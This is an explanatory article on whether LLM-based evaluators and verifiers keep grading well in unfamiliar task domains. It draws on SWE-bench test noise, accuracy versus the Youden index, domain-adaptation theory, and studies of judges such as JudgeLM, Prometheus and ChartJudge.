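# Zero-shot generalisation of LLM-based evaluators to unseen task domains

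## What an LLM-based evaluator is and what counts as a new domain

An LLM-based evaluator, also called a judge, is a large language model that grades the output of other models. It reads a task and one or more attempts at it, then returns a verdict, a score or a preference. When human grading is too slow or too expensive, developers use evaluators to score chatbots on benchmarks, to supply the reward while another model trains, and to choose among several attempts at the same problem. A verifier is an evaluator that judges only whether an output is correct.

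Evaluators often grade material unlike anything their developers had labels for. For example, an evaluator meant for comparing chat answers may end up grading changes to a software project. Zero-shot generalisation means that it still grades well without labelled examples of the new task. Testing this requires knowing what was new to the evaluator and having an independent way to tell which outputs were right.

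### The evaluator as a function

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of evaluators called FARE. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, they treat an evaluator as a function from an input x = (p, q, R) to an output y = (c, j). The protocol p contains the instructions that set the type of judgement and the criteria, q is the original question, and R is the set of responses to grade. The evaluator writes a critique c in ordinary language and gives a final judgement j. Users who want a faster answer can tell it to omit the critique, so that y = (∅, j).

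The protocol determines how many responses R contains and what form j takes. Xu and colleagues use five types of task, which the invented examples below illustrate.

| Task | What R contains | Example | Judgement j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Two answers to one question | Two chatbots explain how vaccines work | "A" or "B" |
| Single rating | One answer | A summary of a news article | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
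| Step-level checking | One answer, split into steps | A solution to an equation with a sign error in line four | The faulty step |
| Verification with a reference | A candidate answer and a reference answer | "3/4", next to an answer key that has "0.75" | Correct or incorrect |
| Verification without a reference | One answer | A repair to a program, with no model solution to compare | Correct or incorrect |

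Researchers have not agreed on one definition. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM judges in software engineering, separates the criteria from the type of evaluation and makes the optional reference answer a separate input. Its definition also allows an evaluator to rank a list of candidates and suggest improvements. Listing the reference separately is useful because a reference answer is extra information about the item being judged, which many evaluators don't have.

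Developers usually turn a language model into an evaluator in one of two ways. They can prompt a general-purpose model with an evaluation protocol, leaving its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on examples of judgements. Prompting came first, often with GPT-4, but researchers soon found that prompted judges could favour an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge had written it. Developers responded by fine-tuning evaluators. According to Xu and colleagues, the early fine-tuned evaluators learned from the outputs of a stronger model and often handled only one or two types of task.

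Generalisation is easier to study in fine-tuned evaluators because their developers can list the judgements used in fine-tuning and compare them with the new task. No such list exists for a prompted model. Its general training may have included unknown amounts of graded essays, code reviews and exam solutions, so there is much less evidence for claiming that a task is new to it. The same doubt applies to the general-purpose model from which a fine-tuned evaluator starts.

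### Degrees of novelty

Suppose a team trains a verifier on one model's labelled solutions to algebra problems. The mildest test uses new responses from the same model to the same problems. A somewhat harder test uses new questions, in this case algebra problems that were not in the training set. Most published scores on held-out data are of this kind. They are in-domain results because the test items come from the same sources as the training items.

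The team could also have the verifier grade solutions written by a different model. This can matter a good deal, since a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) kept the judges and a set of 250 programming problems fixed and varied only which coding agent had written the answers, across 35 public submissions. The judges' error rates differed from agent to agent.

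Another kind of change is a new answer format. The algebra problems stay the same, but the solutions are now short computer programs or photographs of handwriting. Finally, the domain itself can change. A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter, form of output and standard of success, such as repairing code or answering research questions from the web. When the algebra verifier starts to grade software repairs, the questions, the writers, the format and the meaning of "correct" all change together. If its scores drop, the drop alone does not show which change caused it.

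These degrees describe what has changed, not how difficult the change is for the evaluator. An evaluator might well handle an unfamiliar format but fail on a familiar one when a better model supplies the answers.

### What strict zero-shot rules out

Strict zero-shot use means that no labelled examples from the new domain appear in the evaluator's training data or prompt, or are used to tune the prompt or choose thresholds. Several common practices break this condition.

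The most visible way to use labels from the target domain is a few-shot prompt, in which the developer includes a handful of graded examples from that domain. Prompt tuning is easier to overlook. If a researcher tries ten wordings on labelled target items and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels, the final prompt depends on those labels even though it contains no examples. Labels can also be used to set a threshold. An evaluator that returns a number between 0 and 1 needs a cut-off for acceptance, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that tuning this cut-off takes labelled data beyond the set used to test the evaluator. By the same reasoning, a team that tries five evaluators on labelled target items and reports only the best has used the labels too.

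Further training on the target domain, even a small amount, is the clearest violation of the zero-shot condition. Xu and colleagues trained FARE on 15,000 more pairs of code samples to produce a code evaluator, so the evaluator's results on code show adaptation with little extra data, not strict zero-shot transfer.

The zero-shot condition allows the prompt to describe the target task and the developer to look at unlabelled outputs from the new domain. A reference answer for the item being judged is a borderline case because it can supply most of the domain knowledge that the evaluator lacks, even though it is not an example of a judgement. Results with and without references therefore need to be reported separately. Since the condition concerns only labelled examples supplied on purpose, the underlying model may still have seen the test questions or their answers during its general training.

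### How SWE-bench grades a patch

To test an evaluator in a new domain, a researcher needs reference labels, which are outcomes from another source that the evaluator's verdicts can be scored against. Software repair provides many of these labels because a computer can check a repair by running the program. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled from GitHub, the website where many programmers store and discuss their code.

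Each problem begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, in a repository, the full collection of a project's files. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that they then merged. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then discarded any that would not install or for which no test went from failing to passing after the fix. That left 2,294 problems.

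An AI agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, but not the tests. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The issue averages 195 words and the code averages 438,000 lines, of which the developers' own patch typically changes only a few dozen.

1. The grading software restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it.
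2. It adds the developers' changes to the test files.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If this fails, it tries to repair the formatting of the patch, and a second failure counts as a score of zero.
4. It runs the test files that the developers had changed.
5. It compares the results with two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check that the rest of the program still works. The patch resolves the issue only if every test on both lists passes.

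Every problem has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. Two smaller sets, Lite (300 problems) and Verified (500 problems), are widely used. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Verified was created by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems to filter out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

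An evaluator can judge a patch by reading it alongside the issue, without running any code, and researchers can then check the verdict against the test results. The material is also far from what most evaluators have been trained on. Xu and colleagues found that existing data for pairwise training dealt largely with chat, and their own step-level data is entirely mathematics. In the survey by He and colleagues, 27 of 42 studies had judges grade generated code, but only five had them grade patches. Many agents have attempted the same problems, so researchers can keep the issues fixed and vary the agent that writes the patch. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by September 2025.

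### How far the tests themselves err

A patch can pass its tests and still be incorrect. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches from three coding tools that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They call such patches plausible.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another test file covers. In their simplest check, Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each repository, and on average 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed. This check alone lowered the tools' resolution rates, the share of all problems they solve, by 4.5 percentage points.

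They then looked for errors that even the full test suite misses. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write new tests that pass under the agent's patch and fail under the developers' patch, or the reverse. One case concerns sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a certain setting, creating a point in the plane crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were real numbers. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch switched the check off under that setting. Both patches passed the benchmark's tests, but when a new test used an imaginary coordinate, only the agent's patch accepted it.

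PatchDiff found differences in behaviour in 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour closely enough. They applied the proportion judged incorrect to all the divergent patches, added the patches that only the full test suite had caught, and estimated that 11.0% of plausible patches are wrong. This would make the published resolution rates too high by 6.4 points on average (the abstract gives 6.2). Because the estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, the true figure could be higher.

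The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. In one problem, they import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI says the tests are this strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. The 138 problems were selected as hard cases, so the rate does not apply to the whole set. Even so, the flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of Verified. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had memorised some of the fixes.

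Errors in the test results limit how well an evaluator can score. If 11% of the test-passing patches are wrong, a perfect evaluator, which accepts all working patches and no others, will reject them, and the benchmark will count each rejection as a mistake. The evaluator can agree with the tests on at most 89% of the patches that pass. The benchmark will also count it as wrong for accepting any good patches that the tests wrongly fail. Li therefore treats test results as a reference standard and not as ground truth, and small differences between good evaluators deserve little weight when the labels are this noisy.

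The tests also leave out some of what maintainers want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR adds that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Still, a judge that predicts test results well may be poor at predicting which patches maintainers would merge.

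### Accuracy, false acceptance and the Youden index

A verifier's verdicts fall into four groups. Let TP be the number of correct outputs that it accepts and FN the number of correct outputs that it rejects. Let FP be the number of failed outputs that it accepts and TN the number of failed outputs that it rejects. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- acceptance rate on correct outputs = TP / (TP + FN)
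- false acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Youden index J = acceptance rate on correct outputs − false acceptance rate

J is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none. A negative J means the evaluator accepts failed outputs at a higher rate than correct ones. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2, so guessing scores 0.5.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. In the invented example below, one evaluator accepts every patch, and the other accepts 80% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones. Each grades two batches of 100 patches.

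| Evaluator | Batch | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 correct, 10 failed | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| Selective | 90 correct, 10 failed | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Accepts everything | 30 correct, 70 failed | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| Selective | 30 correct, 70 failed | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |

The evaluator that cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones has the higher accuracy on the first batch. Comparing the two batches is just as informative about generalisation, because domains differ in how often outputs are correct. An evaluator that accepts everything would appear to improve by 60 points from the second batch to the first.

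The problem also arises with real judges. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, which 8.3% of the responses contained. The second judge was more accurate (90% against 85%), but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) because it caught many more of the violations.

J also determines how much a judge shrinks the difference between two systems. If a share x of a system's outputs is correct, the judge will accept a share y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x), where TPR is its acceptance rate on correct outputs and FPR is its acceptance rate on incorrect ones. If two systems' true success rates differ by Δx, their judged rates differ by J · Δx. With the selective evaluator above, agents that solve 60% and 70% of their tasks would appear to solve 56% and 62%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six points. This calculation assumes that the judge has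 the same error rates for both systems, which is not true in Li's data.

J is imprecise when either correct or failed outputs are rare. In a batch with ten failed patches, changing the verdict on one of them moves J by 0.1. For an evaluator that returns a score, J also depends on the threshold, so many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random correct output receives a higher score than a random failed one.

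Accuracy is a fair measure for pairwise judges because one of the two answers is always better, which makes the classes balanced. This holds only if the order of the answers does not affect the judge's choice. To check this, researchers often run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and give credit only if the judge picks the right answer both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, called consistent accuracy, rather than 50%.

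### What theory promises about a new domain

The standard learning-theory result on when a classifier will work outside its training domain comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). The paper defines a domain as a distribution D over inputs together with a labelling function f that gives the right label for each input. For a verifier, an input is a question with a response, and the label is "correct" or "incorrect". The subject matter and form of output shape D, and f is the standard of success.

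Write S for the source domain, where the labels are, and T for the target domain. Let H be the set of evaluators under consideration and h one of its members. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h gives the wrong label on a random input from S, and ε_T(h) is the same for T. The bound is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

The error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the old domain, a penalty for how different the inputs are, and a penalty for how much the two domains differ in what counts as correct.

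The HΔH-divergence, d, is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of evaluators in H, between how often a pair disagrees on inputs from S and how often it disagrees on inputs from T. Computing d requires no labels because it depends only on disagreements between evaluators. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any member of H achieves, and h* is the member that achieves it.

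The bound follows from three inequalities. On the target domain, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than on the source domain, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same approach, which links source and target error through a divergence, across the field's results.

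In practice, λ can be large even when d is zero. Suppose a verifier learns from test results and must then predict which patches maintainers will merge, on exactly the same set of patches. The inputs have not changed, so d is zero. Suppose also that 60% of the patches pass the tests and that maintainers would refuse half of those, in line with METR's finding. The two standards then conflict on 30% of all patches, and on each of these any evaluator must be wrong by one standard or the other. So λ is at least 0.30, however capable the evaluator. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, training on the source domain alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

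A small λ does not guarantee success either, because the bound is only an upper limit on error, and for language models it is usually too loose to be useful. A language model can tell a software patch from a chat answer almost every time. If H contains a rule that separates the two kinds of input this well, along with the rule that accepts everything, d comes close to its maximum of 2. Half of d is then close to 1, which an error rate can never exceed anyway. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on error for the moves that matter most here, from chat or mathematics to code, though an evaluator may still transfer well across them.

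The terms are also hard to estimate. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the divergence involves a search over all pairs of evaluators, which is difficult in practice. The finite-sample version of the bound adds a term that grows with the complexity of H, and for a model with billions of parameters this term would be far larger than the others. A more basic problem is that a prompted evaluator has no well-defined source domain S to measure from, because its general training mixed many kinds of text. Computing λ requires labels from the target domain. Under strict zero-shot conditions, a researcher has to collect these labels separately and use them only to test the evaluator, not to build it.

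## Judges fine-tuned on a single kind of judgement

Since theory puts no useful limit on an evaluator's error in a new domain, researchers have to measure it. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open language models on collections of judgements and reported that the models rivalled GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as judges. Most of those reports relied on in-domain results. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges on one another's tests. The models are now out of date, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest, but the experiment shows which changes hurt a narrowly trained judge most.

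### Four judges on one another's tests

The four judges learned different kinds of judgement. JudgeLM reads two answers side by side and gives each a score, while PandaLM picks the better of two. Prometheus scores a single answer. Auto-J learned both to choose between answers and to score a single answer. In the table below, the first three columns give the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, where 1 is perfect.

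| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus (13B), asked to compare | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus (13B), scoring each answer alone | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (late 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

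Some tests are harder than others (GPT-4 scores eight points lower in the second column than in the first), so judges are best compared within a column. JudgeLM beats PandaLM by 16 points on its own test. On PandaLM's test, PandaLM leads JudgeLM by less than a point, and Auto-J, which did not train on PandaLM's data, beats them both.

Changing the type of judgement lowered performance much more. When asked to compare two answers, Prometheus matched the labels on the JudgeLM test only 24.6% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it matched them 54.2% of the time. The unfamiliar form of the question therefore lowered agreement by about 30 points. Prometheus still trailed JudgeLM by 28 points with separate scoring, so the form of the question explains only part of the gap.

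JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare pairs of answers, and their scores for single answers correlated weakly with the reference scores. Auto-J did better, perhaps because it was trained on both kinds of judgement, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters.

The most worrying result came from LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which one follows the user's instruction and the other does not. In its four adversarial subsets, the wrong answer looks better because it is, for example, longer or more fluent. The four judges scored between 17% and 47% on these subsets, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the four judges must have been following a rule that favoured polish. Such a rule can work well on ordinary test sets, where good answers also tend to be well written.

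### Is such a judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier", a model that has fitted the patterns in one set of labelled examples and lost the general ability to follow instructions.

To support this, they trained three new models on each of the four judges' training sets. The first was Vicuna, an open chatbot model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote its verdict as text in the usual way. The second was Vicuna with a new output layer that returned a label or number directly. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that classifies text and cannot hold a conversation.

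| Training and test data | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa, classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy) | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM (accuracy) | 72.4 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J (agreement) | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 |
| Prometheus (correlation) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

DeBERTa performed about as well as the others on three of the four tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that it failed on Auto-J's because many items exceed the 512 tokens (words or parts of words) that it can read at once. The three models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 score between any two models' verdicts was 83 to 85, compared with 64 to 65 between any of them and GPT-4.

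This is good evidence that the in-domain tests do not require a large language model. It is weaker evidence about new domains, because two models can agree on familiar items and behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues report results for a DeBERTa judge on only one test outside the training data, LLMBar. It beat all four published judges on every adversarial subset but scored below 50% on three of them.

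If the judges had become pure classifiers, changing their instructions should have made little difference. Some results fit this prediction. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format when told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. On a test of toxic messages, Auto-J scored 87.4% with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% with its original prompt. But on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues describe performance under the two prompts as roughly the same, which is not true of this result.

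In one study, adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. It also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the loss is not unique to fine-tuned judges.

A more serious gap in the argument is the lack of a baseline. Huang and colleagues did not run the models on these tests before fine-tuning, so they cannot show that the judges lost general ability. Their comparison with GPT-4 does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of using a far more capable model. For scoring pairs of answers, at least, the models may have had little ability to lose. In *JudgeLM*, which introduced the judge of that name, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found that the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of questions before fine-tuning.

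Huang and colleagues found a way to spot some bad verdicts without labels. They measured how widely a judge spread its probabilities over possible next words, then subtracted the same quantity for the model it was fine-tuned from. Concentrated probabilities indicate confidence. On the half of the PandaLM test where JudgeLM was more confident, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% on a random half. Sending the less confident half of each test to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 scored alone. The method ranks verdicts by how far to trust them, but measuring the judge's accuracy in a new domain still requires labels.

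### JudgeLM's success on toxic messages

Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about their own judge, JudgeLM. They fine-tuned Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 questions, each with two answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. They then tested the largest model on ToxicChat, which they call an out-of-distribution benchmark, and concluded that JudgeLM can generalise to such data.

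In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected messages that real users had sent to a public demo of Vicuna and labelled each as toxic or not. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic messages that the system flags, and F1 combines the two. The Youden index J can be calculated from the other figures.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | J |
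|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.7 | 54.8 | 69.9 | 61.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 52.2 | 73.2 | 60.9 | 0.63 |
| JudgeLM (33B) | 89.7 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 0.56 |
| Calling every message harmless | about 87 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise accuracy and precision, the two measures on which JudgeLM looks best. The accuracy means little because most of the messages are harmless. Lin and colleagues labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 messages by hand, after software had set aside the rest as almost certainly harmless. They score systems only on the hand-labelled messages. About 7.2% of the whole set is toxic, which comes to roughly 13% of the hand-labelled messages. The share calculated from JudgeLM's accuracy, precision and recall is nearly the same. A system that calls every message harmless would therefore be right about 87% of the time, less than three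 points below JudgeLM.

J is a better measure. JudgeLM's J is 0.56, so it clearly separates toxic messages from harmless ones, although it misses more of the toxic ones than GPT-4 or the moderation service. Its training therefore transferred to some extent to a criterion that was not among the four it was trained on.

Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier, roberta-base, on half of ToxicChat and reached an F1 of 72.1 on the other half. When they trained it on other toxicity datasets instead, its F1 on ToxicChat ranged from 0 to 51.6. JudgeLM's 60.3 is higher than any of those scores but lower than the 72.1 from training on ToxicChat itself. The comparison is rough because test conditions differed between the two papers. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 20.6 in one and 61.4 in the other.

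It is also debatable how new this domain was. Although the standard was new, ToxicChat consists of messages from chatbot users, which were familiar material. Vicuna learned from conversations that chatbot users had shared on a website called ShareGPT, and Zhu and colleagues drew some of JudgeLM's training questions from the same source. They do not report how Vicuna does on ToxicChat without training as a judge, so the skill may have come from the starting model and not from that training.

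These results do not directly contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who tested Auto-J and Prometheus, but not JudgeLM, on ToxicChat. Both judges did worse than GPT-4, even though Huang and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each. Because of that search, the test was not strictly zero-shot.

Better evidence for JudgeLM comes from the PandaLM test, which has human labels. Zhu and colleagues report 65.1% agreement with those labels for the 7-billion-parameter model, 69.0% for the 13-billion and 75.2% for the 33-billion. GPT-4 scored 66.5% and PandaLM itself 59.3%. About 49% of the test questions are in categories absent from JudgeLM's own benchmark, such as business and summarising. A judge can evidently handle new subjects well when it is still making the kind of judgement it learned, which here was comparing two chatbot answers.

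### Separating new questions from new answer-writers

Moving a judge between published tests changes several things at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, changed the questions and the answer-writers separately. They treat the input to a pairwise judge as a draw from two distributions:

X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of responses. Each input has one question and two responses.

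Most of the experiments use DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. Singh and colleagues had nine language models attempt each problem 20 times. The models fell into a weak group, generally older, that solved 17% to 26% of problems on an average attempt, and a strong group that solved 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired correct and incorrect solutions from the same model, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising the stronger model.

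They fine-tuned three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on either weak or strong responses, using three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce correct judgements written by GPT-4o, the teacher model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it sees a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair and learns to make the correct one more likely relative to the other. The third method combines the two. All scores are consistent accuracy, the share of pairs the judge gets right with the responses shown in both orders.

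To measure generalisation to new questions, Singh and colleagues used two test sets. One contains questions from the training set with newly written responses. The other contains questions that the judge never saw, from the same source and with responses by the same models. Their measure is the difference between the two scores:

QuestionGen_weak = Acc_weak,unseen(J_weak) − Acc_weak,seen(J_weak)

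QuestionGen_strong = Acc_strong,unseen(J_strong) − Acc_strong,seen(J_strong)

J_weak is the judge trained on weak responses (J stands for a judge, not the Youden index). The subscripts on Acc show which group wrote the test responses and whether the judge trained on the questions. A negative value means the judge does worse on new questions. The table gives the values on DeepScaleR in percentage points, calculated from the scores Singh and colleagues report. The first number in each cell is for J_weak and the second is for the judge trained on strong responses.

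| Starting model | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.1 / −4.2 | −4.5 / −2.8 | −4.9 / −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.1 / +0.6 | −4.6 / −5.5 | −4.7 / −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | −4.7 / −2.4 | −8.0 / −9.4 | −5.5 / −10.2 |

All but one of the 18 judges did worse on new questions. The untrained models' scores differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so the new questions were not much harder. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the drops were smaller, between 1.1 and 4.5 points.

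SFT usually produced the smallest drop, and Singh and colleagues say that it generalises best, but it also improved the judges least. On new questions with strong responses, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% untrained, 47.7% after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 71.1% after both. The version trained with both was the most accurate but also had the largest drop.

DPO on strong responses raised Mistral-24B's score by 41 points on the questions it had trained on and by 32 points on new ones. About three quarters of the improvement carried over, so the drops do not mean that the judges had merely memorised their training questions. Both results are in-domain, however.

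### Why future writers are harder to judge than past ones

Singh and colleagues also asked what happens when new and stronger models write the answers. They took judges trained on weak responses and compared their scores on strong and weak ones:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

On DeepScaleR, the trained judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on strong responses across all nine combinations of model and method. The untrained models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on these responses. The average drop was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained models, so most of it seems to come from strong responses being harder to judge rather than from a failure to generalise beyond the training data.

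Two other measures keep the test responses fixed and change only the training data, so the difficulty of the test cancels out:

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging 4.1. BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 and averaged −1.1. On average, training on strong responses instead of weak ones gained about four points on the newer writers and lost about one on the older ones. Past writers are easy in the sense that a judge trained on new responses can replace an old one with little loss.

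A plausible explanation is that a judge has to learn to check reasoning closely to find the subtler mistakes of strong models, and that skill also works on cruder errors. A judge trained on weak responses may learn only cruder checks that miss subtle errors. Singh and colleagues measured the asymmetry but did not test its cause.

The paper's scores do not support two of its more specific claims. The text says that larger judges benefit more from newer data and reports a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B under DPO. In the full table, that gain is 4.4 points, and the 7.6-point gain is for the smaller Ministral-8B under the combined method. The abstract says that DPO-trained judges consistently improve on older responses, but Mistral-24B lost 2.3 points on DeepScaleR.

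Updating an old judge worked much less well than training a new one. The Mistral-24B judge trained on weak responses scored 65.4% on strong responses, and an extra round of DPO on strong responses raised this only to 66.1%. The judge trained on strong responses from the start scored 69.7%.

### A chart judge that failed on molecules

The judges in these experiments on DeepScaleR all remained far better than their starting models, but ChartJudge-2B did not. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) built it to grade descriptions of charts and answers to questions about them. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that reads both images and text, on 9,725 judgements by Gemini 1.5 Pro, including both comparisons and single ratings.

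They then tested it on other chart datasets, with different models writing the answers and supplying the reference judgements. The judge outperformed its starting model in all three pairwise tests. The last row of the table is for a different kind of image, drawings of molecules, where the judge had to choose the better of two captions.

| Pairwise test | Qwen2-VL-2B (starting model) | ChartJudge-2B |
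|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts (OpenCQA) | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| Captions on a chart's structure (VisText L1) | 27.2 | 64.6 |
| Captions on a chart's content (VisText L2/L3) | 3.0 | 52.3 |
| Captions for molecules (ChEBI-20-MM) | 80.3 | 49.5 |

The gains on charts come partly from following the required format more often. A score of 3.0% is far worse than guessing, which suggests the starting model was giving unusable or one-sided answers there. Fine-tuning raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 78.9% to 95.9% across the chart datasets. The gains mostly disappear in single ratings, where ChartJudge-2B's average error grew on two of the three datasets.

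Fine-tuning lowered the judge's score on molecules by 31 points. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not been fine-tuned as a judge scored 90.6%. Laskar and colleagues report the starting model's score, so their result shows that narrow fine-tuning can destroy an ability to judge that the model already had. Huang and colleagues could only infer this.

The size of the loss is less certain. All 3,000 molecule pairs compare captions by the same two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts. If GPT-4o nearly always preferred one model's captions, a judge could score highly just by favouring that model's style. Laskar and colleagues do not report how often each model won.

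### Narrow data, fixed templates or small models

These losses may have occurred because the training data covered too few subjects, the judge saw only one prompt template or type of judgement, or the model was too small. Of these factors, the studies best isolate the effect of the prompt template.

Laskar and colleagues trained versions of ChartJudge-2B only on comparisons or only on single ratings. Each version lost the ability to make the other type of judgement. The versions shared a starting model and chart data, so neither subject matter nor size can explain the loss.

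Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reference answers, using a 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM and 3,500 training examples. When the prompt included a reference, a judge trained without references agreed with GPT-4 73.1% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a judge trained with them. A judge trained on both kinds of prompt reached 80.4% with references, and without them it agreed slightly more often than the judge trained only without references. Varying the template removed the loss without more questions or a larger model.

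An unfamiliar template can also give a judge a failing score that has little to do with its judgement. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a published judge of images and text, averaged 76.8% on OpenCQA when the prompt asked about one criterion at a time. When Laskar and colleagues asked for two criteria in one prompt, it scored zero because none of its answers followed the required format. In one case it correctly noted that an answer had misread the chart, but added extra text after the structured verdict. The 70-billion-parameter version also failed to follow the format, as did LLaVA-Next, a general-purpose model, so the problem is not limited to the smaller model or to specialised judges.

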